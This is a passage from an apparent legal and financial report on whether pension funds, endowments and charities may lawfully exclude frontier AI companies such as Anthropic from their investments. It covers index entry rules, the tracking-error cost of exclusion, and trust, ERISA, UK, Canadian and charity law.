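The amount index funds buy depends on the company's weight in the index. Most providers base that weight on the free float, meaning the shares that outside investors can trade. Only about 6 percent of Anthropic's shares were in the float at listing, according to an analysis by the research firm Morningstar in Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*, so its first weights are small. The Nasdaq-100 gives such companies more weight because it counts up to three times the float, as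 Schwab Asset Management's *Some Indexes Accelerate Entry for Massive IPOs* explains. For Anthropic, that would be about 18 percent of the company's value.

Several index providers changed their rules in 2026 to let very large companies enter sooner. One was FTSE Russell, whose Russell 3000 covers roughly the 3,000 largest American companies and whose Russell 1000 covers the largest thousand of those. FTSE Russell's *Market Consultation* (2026) announced that a company can join after its fifth day of trading if its float is worth more than the whole of the 500th-largest American company. That threshold was $17.5 billion in May, according to FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026), and no company that listed in the previous five years would have passed it.

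S&P Dow Jones Indices considered similar changes to the S&P 500 and rejected them on 4 June. A new company must still trade for 12 months, have at least 10 percent of its shares in the float, and report a profit for both the latest quarter and the latest four quarters combined. S&P had proposed cutting the wait to six months and exempting very large companies from the other two tests, but decided that size alone did not justify an exception. Roughly $24 trillion is tied to the S&P 500, according to Bloomberg's *S&P Weighs Rule Changes That Would Speed SpaceX S&P 500 Entry* (2026). S&P relaxed the float test for its broad-market indices, so Anthropic can probably join them.

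The profit test may matter as much as the wait. The test uses standard American accounting, so it fully counts the non-cash charge behind most of Anthropic's $104 billion loss for the first nine months of 2026. Unless Anthropic makes enormous profits in the meantime, its four-quarter total will stay negative until it reports results for the third quarter of 2027, around when the 12-month wait ends.

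Several of Anthropic's entry dates fell close to scheduled index reviews, and the providers combined the entries with the reviews. The dates below come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* and Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026), and the usual waiting periods come from Vanguard.

| Index | Usual wait for a very large new company | Anthropic's entry |
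|---|---|---|
| MSCI Global Standard | 10 trading days | Close of 30 November 2026 |
| Russell 1000 | 5 trading days | 14 December 2026 |
| FTSE All-World | 5 trading days | 21 December 2026 |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days, if among the 40 largest | 21 December 2026 |
| S&P 500 | 12 months, plus the profit and float tests | November 2027 at the earliest |

New York City's pension funds track the Russell 3000, which includes every company in the Russell 1000, so they will automatically become shareholders of a company that joins the smaller index, a city spokesperson told AFP in a report carried by Daily Sabah. The bank Berenberg estimated that index funds of all kinds could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). None of that money goes to Anthropic, and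 the buying does not guarantee a higher share price. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7 percent on the day the company entered the Nasdaq-100, Mint reported.

Index rules affect far more money than any one owner's exclusion list, and asset owners can try to influence them. FTSE Russell consulted owners as well as managers before it changed its rules. It asked whether to relax, for very large companies, its requirement that public shareholders hold at least 5 percent of the votes, and kept the requirement after finding too little support for the change. An index provider could in principle adopt an AI safety condition in the same way, but it would need a test it could apply to every company, and support from clients who mostly want the index to mirror the market.

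### What an exclusion costs

Suppose the excluded companies have a weight *w* in the index, and the manager spreads the money over all the other companies in proportion to their weights. The index return is a weighted average:

index return = *w* × return of the excluded + (1 − *w*) × return of the rest

The portfolio earns only the return of the rest. Subtracting the first from the second gives the difference:

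portfolio return − index return = *w* × (return of the rest − return of the excluded)

If the excluded companies make up 10 percent of the index and return 25 percent while the rest return 5 percent, the index returns 7 percent and a portfolio without them returns 5 percent. The 2-point shortfall is their 10 percent weight times the 20-point gap between their return and that of the rest. If the excluded companies instead return 20 points less than the rest, the portfolio beats the index by 2 points.

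Nobody knows the gap in advance, so investors look at how widely it might vary. Tracking error is the standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's return and the index's. Because *w* multiplies the gap, and treating *w* as fixed over the year, the formula becomes:

tracking error = *w* × standard deviation of (return of the rest − return of the excluded)

Excluding only Anthropic would remove an estimated 0.2 percent of the Russell 1000. FTSE Russell calculated in May that a $70 billion float would give SpaceX 0.11 percent of the index. Anthropic's offering raised $93.5 billion at $83 a share, including the underwriters' extra shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). That is about 1.13 billion shares, worth about $126 billion at $111.50, the price at which they first traded and have since passed again. The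 estimate scales SpaceX's weight in proportion to that value.

A broad exclusion would cover the large technology companies that train their own advanced models. By Mint's weights, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta make up 29.5 percent of the Nasdaq-100. (This leaves out SpaceX, the owner of xAI, because the 4.86 percent weight Mint lists appears to reflect its full market value and not its float.) But few pension funds track the Nasdaq-100. Dünya's *Dev fonlar ABD hisselerini azaltıyor* puts the four companies plus Apple, Nvidia and Tesla at about 30 percent of the S&P 500 at the end of July. If the four account for the same share of that group's combined weight as they do in the Nasdaq-100, they make up about 16 percent of the S&P 500. A stricter definition would exclude only Alphabet and Meta, which make up about 7 percent of the index on the same assumption.

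The table uses assumed standard deviations of 60 percent a year for a single newly listed company and 15 percent for a group of large established ones.

| Excluded companies | Index | Weight | Assumed standard deviation of the gap | Tracking error | Shortfall if the excluded are 20 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Russell 1000 | 0.2% | 60% | 0.12% | 0.04 points |
| Alphabet and Meta | S&P 500 | 7% | 15% | 1.1% | 1.4 points |
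| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | S&P 500 | 16% | 15% | 2.4% | 3.2 points |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Nasdaq-100 | 29.5% | 15% | 4.4% | 5.9 points |

The narrow exclusion costs almost nothing. A pension fund with $10 billion in the Russell 1000 would leave out about $20 million of Anthropic shares, and if Anthropic beat the rest of the market by 50 percentage points in a year, the fund would miss about $10 million. Excluding the four large companies from the S&P 500 produces a tracking error of 2.4 percent. The portfolio would then finish within 2.4 percentage points of the index in about two years out of three, if the yearly gaps between them average zero and follow a bell curve. A tracking error of that size is normal for an active manager but large for an investor that chose an index fund to match the market. Whether trustees may accept such a cost is a legal question.

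The tracking error from the narrow exclusion will grow as Anthropic's earlier investors become free to sell. Northern Trust's *Upcoming mega cap IPOs* points out that the later release of locked-up shares could be a larger event for an index than the listing. At $111.50 a share, a float of $1 trillion would be about half the company. Anthropic's weight in the Russell 1000 would then rise to about 1.6 percent and the tracking error, on the same assumption, to almost 1 percent.

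A manager can lower the tracking error by replacing the excluded companies with others whose shares tend to move with them. If buying more Nvidia and Broadcom cuts the standard deviation of the gap from 15 to 10 percent, the tracking error from excluding the four companies falls from 2.4 to 1.6 percent. But the owner then has more money in the excluded companies' suppliers. This would suit an owner that objects only to the developers but does little for one that wants less money in AI.

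### Reductions over concentration in 2026

Several large pension funds moved away from the index in 2026, citing financial reasons rather than the safety of AI systems. According to a Financial Times survey reported in Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*, Australian Retirement Trust, La Caisse of Quebec and Britain's People's Pension, which together manage roughly $700 billion, all gave American shares less weight than a global index does. They were worried about high prices and the dependence of supposedly diversified portfolios on a few technology companies.

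Jimmy Louca, a senior portfolio manager at Australian Retirement Trust, said he did not expect a crash like the dot-com one, but that prices in the AI sector and in America generally had become high. Vincent Delisle, who runs liquid markets at La Caisse, called AI risk one of the most important factors in allocating its share portfolio. He meant investment risk, chiefly that the big companies' profits may not grow as fast as investors expect.

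The People's Pension provides the clearest figures. American shares make up about 49 percent of its main global share portfolio, down from 53 percent at the end of 2025. They make up about 64 percent of the MSCI ACWI, a global index. The exclusion formula also applies here, with the 15-point difference in place of *w*. If American shares beat the rest of the world by 20 points in a year, the portfolio would trail the index by 3 points, about as much as the S&P 500 investor in the table would lose by excluding four of the largest technology companies. So at least one large pension fund already accepts a departure of that size when it sees a financial case. It still invests heavily in the same companies, though. If it cut all its American holdings evenly, each company's weight in the portfolio would be about three quarters of its weight in the index.

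The other two funds also still invest in AI. Dünya reports that Australian Retirement Trust's active managers of international shares hold slightly less of the big AI companies than the global index does, and that the fund still sees opportunities in data centres and energy for AI. It might therefore depend less on Alphabet's share price while helping to pay for the data centres where AI companies train their models. La Caisse's technology shares contributed to a 14.6 percent return on its share portfolio in the first half of the year, a percentage point more than its benchmark.

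Other institutions may follow. The consultancy Marsh surveyed 430 of them, and about a third planned to reduce their American shares over the next 12 months, twice the proportion of a year earlier, according to Lider. They may not carry out these plans, and the survey covered American shares as a whole, so it doesn't measure how many institutions want to own less of any AI company.

Funds that reduce their holdings in large technology companies early can miss later gains. Seven of Australia's eight biggest industry pension funds cut their holdings in companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Alphabet over six months, just before those shares rose to new highs, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Australian pension giants trim US tech stakes ahead of market surge*. Australian funds also face an annual performance test set by law. Investment Magazine's *The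 AI boom has left super funds with nowhere to run* (2026) argues that the test and peer rankings do not reward a fund for departing far from its benchmark.

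## What statutes and courts allow trustees to exclude

Trustees can usually exclude a frontier AI company if they have good reason to believe the fund will do better without it. Pension trustees have much less freedom to exclude one for the public good, while charity trustees have more because a charity exists to serve a public purpose. The rules come from trust law, which governs property that one person holds for another's benefit, and from statutes that adapt it to pension funds and endowments.

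### Loyalty and prudence

Fiduciary duty has two main parts, loyalty and prudence. Loyalty requires trustees to act only for the beneficiaries, so a trustee who sells the fund's shares to his brother at a discount breaches it. Prudence requires the care that a sensible person would take with someone else's money. Courts judge prudence mainly by how the trustees reached their decision and what they could have known at the time, so a trustee who puts half the fund into one AI company after reading a newspaper article is imprudent even if the shares then double.

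Trustees can make a decision carefully and still be disloyal to the fund's members. Suppose a pension board studies a company for six months, concludes that its shares are a good investment, and excludes it anyway because the trustees dislike its military contracts. The board has used the members' money to express its own views.

*Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience* (2020), by the American law professors Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, distinguishes exclusions meant to improve a fund's risk and return from those meant to benefit third parties or satisfy an ethical objection. On their reading of American trust law, a trustee may exclude a company for risk and return if the trustee reasonably concludes that this will benefit the beneficiaries financially and has no other motive. A trustee who acts partly for third parties breaches the duty of loyalty even if the fund loses nothing,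 unless the terms of the trust or the beneficiaries permit it. The same list of excluded companies could therefore be lawful at one fund and unlawful at another, depending on why the trustees adopted it.

Trustees who exclude a company to improve returns need a reason to think that other investors underestimate its risk, because the share price may already reflect that risk. If investors expect a lawsuit to cost an AI company a tenth of its value, its shares will be cheaper by about that much, which compensates a buyer for the risk. Trustees also need to review the exclusion when the price changes.

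### Private pension funds in the United States

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most pension plans that private employers offer. It covers about 670,000 plans and 90 million workers and retirees (Ballotpedia, 2026). Section 404 requires a fiduciary to act solely in the interest of the plan's members and their beneficiaries, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying reasonable expenses. Fiduciaries must also diversify the investments and show the care and skill of someone familiar with such work. *Overview of the legal rules on the extent to which ESG factors* (Firman, Bennett and O'Brien, 2026) describes this standard as closer to a prudent expert than a prudent person.

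Fiduciaries must follow the plan's documents only where those documents are consistent with ERISA. An employer therefore can't relieve the fiduciaries of their duty to judge whether an AI ban serves the members by writing the ban into the plan.

The Supreme Court explained what counts as a benefit in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014). Employees of an Ohio bank held its shares through a retirement plan, and the price fell 74 percent in about two years around the financial crisis. They sued the plan's fiduciaries for keeping the shares. The fiduciaries replied that Congress wanted employees to own part of their employer, so courts should presume that the investment was prudent. All nine justices rejected that presumption and held that the benefits fiduciaries must pursue are financial, such as retirement income, and do not include the less tangible advantages of employee ownership.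 The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, relied on this holding in *Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments* (2020). The case did not concern an ethical exclusion, but its reasoning makes it hard for a trustee to count a safer world among the benefits of a pension.

The justices also made it hard to sue fiduciaries for failing to exclude a company. Employees generally cannot win by arguing that fiduciaries should have known from public information alone that the market had overvalued a listed share. An employee who sued because a plan held Anthropic at the top of a bubble would probably face the same obstacle.

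*Spence v. American Airlines* concerned retirement plans that had excluded no investments. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued the airline and its benefits committee on behalf of the plans' members. The asset manager BlackRock ran ordinary index funds for the plans and voted the shares, sometimes for climate proposals. In January 2025, after a trial, Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal court in northern Texas ruled that the airline and the committee had breached their duty of loyalty. BlackRock was a large shareholder in American and had helped finance its debt, and the judge found that the airline had let this relationship and its own climate goals influence how it oversaw BlackRock. He found no breach of prudence, because the committee had followed the industry's usual practices.

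In September 2025, O'Connor refused to award damages because Spence had not proved that the plans lost money. He instead ordered changes to how the airline ran them, including independent committee members and a bar on voting the plans' shares for non-financial purposes. A trial judge's rulings do not bind other courts, but they show how an employer's interests can taint an investment decision. If Google's retirement committee excluded OpenAI, an employee could ask whether the committee was protecting the plan's members or Google.

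#### The Labor Department's rule

Since 2020, each administration has issued or proposed its own version of the Department of Labor's regulation on investment duties. The first Trump administration issued a rule that year requiring fiduciaries to base decisions on financial factors. The Biden administration declined to enforce it and replaced it with *Prudence and Loyalty in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights* (2022), which was still in force in late 2026. The 2022 rule requires fiduciaries to base decisions on factors they reasonably consider relevant to risk and return, which may include the economic effects of environmental, social or governance (ESG) matters. A documented concern that an AI company faces heavy legal claims would fit this standard.

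The 2022 rule also contains a tiebreaker. If a fiduciary prudently concludes that two investments serve the plan's financial interests equally well, he may choose between them for other reasons. Suppose a committee compares two index funds with the same fee, one of which leaves out Anthropic. By the previous section's estimate, leaving it out would cause a tracking error of about 0.12 percent. The committee might reasonably call the funds equal and choose the one without Anthropic on safety grounds. It would struggle to justify the same choice if the fund left out Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, because the fund's return might then be several points above or below the market's in a single year.

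Another provision covers plans in which employees choose from a menu of funds, such as a 401(k), the usual American workplace savings plan. The fiduciary may consider employees' preferences when selecting the funds, provided that each one is a prudent choice. Employees can therefore ask for a fund that excludes AI companies.

On 23 November 2026, the Labor Department proposed to remove both provisions. The proposal would require fiduciaries to act "with the exclusive purpose of maximizing" members' interests in their retirement income or financial benefits, according to the National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules*. Fiduciaries could not weigh non-financial aims at any stage of choosing investments. They could still listen to members' preferences, but could act on them only where their duties of prudence and loyalty allowed. The proposal would go further than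 the 2020 rule, which kept a version of the tiebreaker, according to K&L Gates' *DOL Takes Another Swing At ESG* (2026).

The proposal would allow ESG funds, and a fiduciary could still exclude an AI company for its effect on risk and return. Fiduciaries would keep their duties to be prudent and to diversify, so "maximizing" doesn't mean chasing the highest return. But one official told reporters that fiduciaries would "very rarely" find an ESG or impact fund appropriate, according to *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026). Such funds were already uncommon in 2025, when about 5 percent of 401(k) plans offered one.

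Comments on the proposal are due by 25 January 2027, and the 2022 rule applies until the department adopts a final one. A federal district court upheld the 2022 rule, including its tiebreaker, against a challenge by a coalition of 25 states. The department now disputes that ruling. A committee that relies on the tiebreaker today has little long-term protection, because the department warns that it could still pursue earlier decisions that breached ERISA.

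A statute could settle the matter for longer than a regulation. In January 2026, the House narrowly passed a bill to add a financial-factors-only standard to ERISA, according to PLANSPONSOR's *DOL’s Replacement ESG Rule Reaches White House*. The Senate had not advanced the bill by July, Ballotpedia reported.

401(k) plans have rarely offered funds that hold unlisted companies such as OpenAI. In March 2026, the Labor Department proposed a safe harbour that would protect fiduciaries from claims of imprudence if they follow certain steps when choosing menu options, including funds with private assets. Groom Law Group's *DOL Unveils Comprehensive Safe Harbor for Alternative Investments* lists six factors for fiduciaries to consider. The proposal would make it easier to add such funds but would not require it, so a committee that never offers funds holding private companies does not need an AI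 exclusion for those companies.

### Public pension funds in the United States

ERISA doesn't cover state and local government pension funds. State constitutions, statutes and trust law govern them, often in wording similar to ERISA's. A state legislature can therefore require its pension fund to exclude a company or forbid the fund from doing so, as some state anti-boycott laws do for other industries.

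*Wong v. New York City Employees' Retirement System* might have tested whether a public board can exclude an industry on its own initiative. In 2023, a group of city employees and a nonprofit sued three of the city's pension funds over a decision to sell about $4 billion of fossil fuel investments. They argued that the boards had put fighting climate change ahead of returns. In July 2024, a state trial court dismissed the case without deciding whether they were right. It held that the employees had no standing (the right to sue) because they had suffered no injury. They belonged to defined benefit plans, which promise a set pension however well the investments perform. The employees appealed, but there is no known appeal ruling on whether the divestment was lawful.

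The US Supreme Court had taken the same approach to private pensions in *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020). Members of a defined benefit plan will therefore find it hard to challenge an AI exclusion unless it threatens their own payments. An exclusion they can't challenge may still be unlawful. The Labor Department can sue the fiduciaries of a private plan, and state officials may be able to sue a public board. Members of a defined contribution plan can more easily show a loss because their pensions depend directly on investment returns.

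An older case did reach the merits. In the 1980s, Baltimore passed laws requiring its pension funds to sell shares in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. The trustees challenged the laws, and Maryland's highest court upheld them in 1989. The judges accepted that trustees could consider the social consequences of investments if the cost to beneficiaries was minimal, and expected this divestment to cost a small fraction of one percent. The decision helps a public fund that wants to exclude one small AI company more than one that wants to exclude a sixth of the S&P 500. It also concerned a law passed by an elected city council, not a choice by the trustees, and courts in other states need not follow it.

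### Pension schemes in the United Kingdom

Most British private-sector pension schemes are trusts, and their leading case, *Cowan v Scargill*, concerned the mineworkers' scheme. The scheme had about £3 billion and ten trustees, five from the National Coal Board and five from the National Union of Mineworkers. In 1982, the union's trustees, led by its president, Arthur Scargill, refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped adding to its overseas investments, gradually sold those it had, and avoided industries that competed with coal.

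In 1984, Sir Robert Megarry ruled that the union's trustees were in breach of duty. He held that trustees must act in the best interests of present and future beneficiaries, which normally means their best financial interests when the purpose of the trust is to provide money. Many of the beneficiaries were retired miners or widows, for whom the link between a prosperous coal industry and a secure pension was too remote. Megarry added that even a scheme this large was too small for its policy to perceptibly affect the industry. A pension fund that wanted to slow AI by selling shares would face the same objection.

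Megarry allowed for a rare exception. If all the actual and potential beneficiaries were adults with strict moral views on matters such as alcohol or tobacco, they might be better off with a smaller pension than with a larger one earned by investing in those industries. A scheme with thousands of members is unlikely to meet this condition on AI.

#### The Law Commission's two-part test

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a more flexible test in a 2014 report. It said trustees should take into account financial factors, which it defined as any that are relevant to balancing returns against risks. Non-financial factors are those that trustees consider for other reasons, such as to show disapproval of an industry. Trustees may generally act on these if they have good reason to think that members share the concern, and if the decision does not risk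 significant financial detriment to the fund.

Whether a factor is financial or non-financial depends on why the trustees consider it, as the Financial Markets Law Committee's *Pension Fund Trustees and Fiduciary Duties* (2024) emphasises. An AI company's poor safety testing is a financial factor when trustees fear lawsuits against the company, and a non-financial one when they object to the danger it creates for the public.

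Trustees need not poll every member. For example, the commission said that an international ban on cluster bombs can give trustees reason to assume that members object. No comparable treaty bans the training of large AI models, so a board would need better evidence of its members' views. If members are clearly divided, the commission advises trustees to decide on financial factors.

Lawyers disagree about whether the test is good law. The Supreme Court considered it in the *Palestine Solidarity Campaign* case (2020), which concerned government guidance telling local authority pension funds not to use their investments to boycott foreign countries or British defence companies. The court held by three votes to two that the minister had exceeded his powers. Lord Carnwath described the Law Commission's criteria as lawful and appropriate, but the court didn't have to decide that point, so his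 remarks are not binding. Firman and colleagues report that many pension lawyers consider it unsafe to rely on those remarks. Firman and colleagues themselves take a stricter view, that trustees may act on a non-financial factor only if they expect no added risk and no lower return.

The court also worded the second condition differently. The Law Commission's test rules out a *risk of significant detriment*, while the court referred to a *significant risk of detriment*. A Russell 1000 portfolio that excluded Anthropic might have an even chance of falling behind the index in a given year, but it would fall behind by only about 0.04 points if Anthropic beat the other companies by 20 points. The commission's wording would allow the exclusion because the detriment is tiny, but the court's, read literally, might not, because the risk is significant. Firman and colleagues suggest that the court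 may have changed the test by accident.

#### How far financial factors reach

The Financial Markets Law Committee, a charity that examines legal uncertainty in finance, wrote its paper about climate change, but much of its reasoning applies to AI. It explains that trustees do not have to quantify every risk. They can reject an investment with an attractive projected return because of a danger they can describe only in words, provided they can explain their judgment. Trustees can therefore give weight to the possibility that an AI accident will lead a government to shut down a company's main product, even though nobody can calculate the probability.

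The legal position is less clear when the risk threatens the whole economy. If a failure of AI systems disrupted banks and power grids, most of a pension fund's investments might fall in value together, and diversification would give little protection. In *Clarifying fiduciary duties in pension investments*, O'Brien and Lewis distinguish the effect of such a risk on the fund from the fund's contribution to it. Trustees can plausibly treat the effect on the fund as a financial factor, for instance by holding more cash. It is harder to justify selling AI shares to reduce the fund's contribution, because trustees would have to show that the sale makes the failure less likely and leaves their own members better off.

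O'Brien and Lewis think no board acts because each considers itself too small to make a difference, even if all their members would gain if the boards acted together. They propose amending the investment regulations so that trustees may consider risks to the whole economy, the effects of their investments on the economy and the environment, members' standard of living, and members' views. Trustees could ignore these factors, but courts would have clearer grounds to protect a board that considered them.

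Courts have also been reluctant to force trustees to divest. In *McGaughey v Universities Superannuation Scheme* (2023), members of the main pension scheme for British universities argued that the directors of its trustee company should have planned to sell the scheme's fossil fuel investments. The Court of Appeal dismissed the claim. The members had sued the directors personally rather than the trustee company, so the ruling leaves open whether a better-framed case could succeed.

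#### Exclusions in the trust deed

A British employer that sets up a pension scheme can write exclusions into the trust deed, the document that creates the trust, whereas ERISA largely prevents American employers from doing so. Firman and colleagues list tobacco, oil and cluster munitions as possible examples. An AI safety charity could therefore set up a staff pension scheme whose deed bars investment in frontier AI companies. The trustees would be following the terms of the trust, so they would not need to justify the ban under the two-part test. However, the deed cannot require the employer's consent for investments, because the Pensions Act 1995 overrides such a term. An existing scheme would have to amend its deed to add an exclusion, which it can do only within the limits and for the purposes of its power of amendment.

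#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Pension Schemes Act 2026 became law on 29 April. Two days later, Firman and colleagues still treated the status of the Law Commission's test as unsettled. The act lets the government require some large defined contribution schemes to put 10 percent of their main default fund, the one for members who make no choice, into private assets, with half of that in the UK. The requirement cannot start before 2028, and a scheme can apply for an exemption if the investments would probably not be in its members' best interests. Shares in OpenAI would count as a private asset while the company is unlisted, but property, infrastructure and private loans would also count, so a scheme could meet the requirement without investing in any AI company.

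A new edition of the Stewardship Code, a voluntary standard for how investors oversee the companies they own, took effect on 1 January 2026. Trustees who sign up should be careful about what they promise, because if a scheme says it excludes companies without adequate AI safety policies and then buys one, that statement could be evidence of a breach of trust. Pension schemes must publish a statement of investment principles that explains the extent, if any, to which they take non-financial matters into account. A board that excludes AI companies on ethical grounds should say so there.

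### Where Canada differs

Canadian pension law also centres on prudence and loyalty, but the provinces regulate most workplace plans, and some have addressed ethical or ESG investing directly. Since 2004, Manitoba's pension statute has provided that a plan's administrator does not commit a breach merely by using a non-financial criterion, as long as it otherwise meets its duty of care and the plan's terms do not state otherwise. This gives a Manitoba plan a stronger legal basis for excluding AI investments on ethical grounds than a private plan in the US or Britain has, although no court has interpreted the provision in a published decision. Ontario requires plans to disclose whether and how they take ESG factors into account but does not specify which exclusions are lawful.

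Elsewhere in Canada, the trustees' reasons matter as much as they do in Britain. Firman and colleagues warn that an exclusion with a moral or philosophical aim could breach fiduciary duty even if the plan loses no money. Administrators may also fail in their duty if they disregard ESG factors that could be financially material, according to guidance that Canada's pension regulators issued in 2022. *Hirji v. Canada Pension Plan Investment Board*, which began in 2025, may test this idea. The claimants allege that the national pension plan's investment manager has mishandled the financial risks of climate change. If they win, beneficiaries could bring a similar claim over neglected AI risks.

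### Endowments and charities

A university endowment or foundation funds a purpose such as education or medical research rather than pensions, so its trustees can ask whether an investment helps or harms that purpose.

In the US, the main statute is the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a 2006 model law that every state except Pennsylvania has adopted in some form. It requires a charity to consider its purposes when it invests, subject to any conditions a donor attached to a gift. The charity must act in good faith and with ordinary prudence, and judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio. Besides expected return, inflation and the need for income, the charity must also consider whether an asset has a special relationship or value to its purposes. An AI safety foundation could rely on this factor to exclude a company whose work it exists to oppose. State attorneys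 general, not beneficiaries, usually enforce the act, and they rarely challenge an exclusion.

English law on what charities may exclude from their investments comes mainly from two cases. In *Harries v Church Commissioners* (1992), the Bishop of Oxford and other clergy asked the High Court to rule that the commissioners, who managed much of the Church of England's wealth, had to give more weight to Christian ethics. The commissioners already avoided arms, gambling, alcohol and tobacco, which excluded about 13 percent of the British stock market by value. Sir Donald Nicholls refused to order a stricter policy. He found the existing exclusions lawful because enough other companies remained for a properly diversified portfolio.

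Nicholls held that charity trustees should normally seek the best return consistent with prudence, because more money lets the charity do more good. He described two kinds of case in which they can depart from this rule. In one, the investment conflicts with the charity's work, as tobacco shares would for a cancer research charity. In the other, the investment would make people unwilling to donate to the charity or accept its help, and the trustees must weigh that harm against the financial cost of excluding it. Outside these cases, trustees may respect an ethical objection so long as doing so doesn't put the charity at risk of significant financial detriment, but they may not use its money to make moral statements at the charity's expense.

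In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the High Court allowed two charities to adopt an investment policy that would exclude more than half of listed companies and might lower returns. The charities work on environmental protection and the relief of poverty, and their trustees wanted to avoid companies whose activities were inconsistent with the Paris climate agreement. Mr Justice Michael Green held that trustees may exclude investments they reasonably believe conflict with their charity's purposes, after balancing the seriousness of the conflict against the likely financial loss. He also said they should be cautious about relying on moral grounds alone, because supporters and beneficiaries may reasonably disagree.

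Both cases concern charitable money, so a pension board can't rely on them for the same freedom. A cancer charity might sell the tobacco shares in its endowment because they conflict with its purpose, but the purpose of its staff pension scheme is to pay pensions. The scheme's trustees would need to have a financial reason to sell, find a term in the trust deed that allows it, or meet the Law Commission's test.

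### Four decisions about frontier AI

No known court ruling addresses an exclusion of AI companies. The answers below apply existing legal authorities to four hypothetical decisions in which no term in the plan or trust deed already settles the matter. For an American public fund, the answer depends on state law.

| Reason for the exclusion | Private US pension plan | UK pension scheme | Charity or endowment |
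|---|---|---|---|
| One company looks too risky after a documented review | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| To slow the technology | Unlawful | Probably unlawful, unless members share the aim and the cost is small | Lawful only if it serves the charity's purpose or costs little |
| Members voted for it | Unlawful if the vote is the only reason, though a menu option is possible under the 2022 rule | Perhaps lawful if the cost is small | Supporters' views can count |
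| The companies' work conflicts with a charity's purpose | Not applicable | Not applicable | Lawful if the conflict is real and the trustees have weighed the cost |

Before approving a new share mandate, a pension board asks its advisers to examine a frontier AI company. They report that the founders control the company's board, that the company has committed to large payments for computing, and that it could be sued over harm its models cause. They also explain why they think the share price doesn't fully reflect these problems. The trustees exclude the company and plan to review the decision in a year.

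This is the safest of the four decisions, because it rests on the members' financial interests and a careful process. It would be much weaker if emails showed that the trustees had decided to punish the company before ordering the review. A court might also doubt their reasons if they kept a rival with the same problems and couldn't explain why, or if the employer behind the plan competed with the excluded company. The trustees are safe even if the shares later double, as long as their judgment was reasonable when they made it.

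**Excluding all frontier AI companies to slow the technology.** The same board excludes every frontier AI company because it believes governments need more time to regulate AI. Under ERISA, the exclusion would breach the duty of loyalty because its aim is to benefit the public. A British board would have to pass the Law Commission's test, if courts accept it. That would be difficult, because excluding the four large technology companies could leave an S&P 500 portfolio 3.2 percentage points behind the index in a year when those companies beat the rest of the index by 20 points.

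The board might argue instead that slower AI development would protect its members' other investments from an AI disaster. For this to count as a financial reason, the board would need evidence that the exclusion would slow AI development and that the benefit to its own members would exceed the cost. One fund's sale of listed shares is unlikely to meet that standard, for the reason Megarry gave about coal. The board would have a better case if it joined many other large investors in staying out of a private funding round that the company could not easily fill. For an American public fund, a state law requiring the exclusion could change the answer.

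Suppose a scheme polls its members, 20 percent of them reply, and 70 percent of those want to exclude frontier AI companies. Only 14 percent of all members have asked for the exclusion, so a British board could not safely infer that the membership as a whole shares the concern. A high turnout with little opposition would be better evidence, especially if the poll told members what the exclusion might cost. The trustees would still have to consider the financial detriment themselves, because members cannot make the decision for them.

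Who would pay also matters. In a defined benefit scheme, the employer normally has to make up a shortfall, so the cost of the members' decision would fall largely on the employer. In a defined contribution scheme, each member bears the cost, including those who voted against.

The trustees could add a fund without AI companies to the menu and leave the default fund alone, so that the exclusion applies only to members who choose it. Under the Labor Department's 2022 rule, an American committee may add such a fund because members want it, if the fund is a prudent choice. If the department adopts its proposal unchanged, members' wishes will no longer be enough, and the committee will have to justify the fund on financial grounds.

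A charity may want to exclude companies whose work conflicts with its purpose. For example, a foundation set up to reduce the risk of disasters from advanced technology might exclude companies that train frontier models. Its trustees would have a strong case under *Butler-Sloss* in England, or under the uniform act in most American states, if they recorded why they think the companies increase that risk, estimated the effect on returns, and concluded that the foundation could still pay its grants.

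An animal shelter with the same policy would have a weak case, because training AI models has no obvious connection with homeless dogs. It could still exclude a small company at little cost, or show that its main donors would leave if it kept the shares. A medical research charity might find evidence both for and against exclusion, since the same companies' models could help its scientists find new drugs. The charity's governing document would matter too. A purpose that mentions "the safe development of technology" supports an exclusion much better than one that mentions only "education". If a donor gave money on condition that the charity keep certain shares, the trustees might need the donor's consent or a court order before selling them.

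## Legal limits on limited partners and on investors acting together

A pension board with a sound financial reason to keep its money out of frontier AI companies can still break other laws. Partnership law protects a private fund's creditors and its other investors. Antitrust law protects the customers of companies that investors put under pressure, and some state laws protect favoured industries from investors who avoid them. These rules rarely cause problems for a single investor with an ordinary excuse right or exclusion list. They matter more when one investor decides what a whole fund buys, or when many investors act together.

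### Whether a covenant amounts to control

Limited partners normally can't lose more than they agreed to invest. Suppose a private fund borrows $200 million to buy an AI company and can't repay the bank. A pension fund with a $50 million commitment might lose all of it, but the bank can't pursue the pension fund for the rest of the debt. Under the traditional control rule, a limited partner that helps run the business loses this protection, because a creditor may have believed it was liable for the debts. A general partner might cite this rule to argue against an AI covenant.

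The argument is weak in Delaware. Under section 17-303 of the Delaware Code's *Limited Partnerships* chapter, a limited partner that takes part in control is liable only to people who dealt with the partnership while reasonably believing, based on that partner's conduct, that it was a general partner. The bank would have to show that the pension fund behaved like the manager, for example by negotiating the loan itself, and that this misled the bank.

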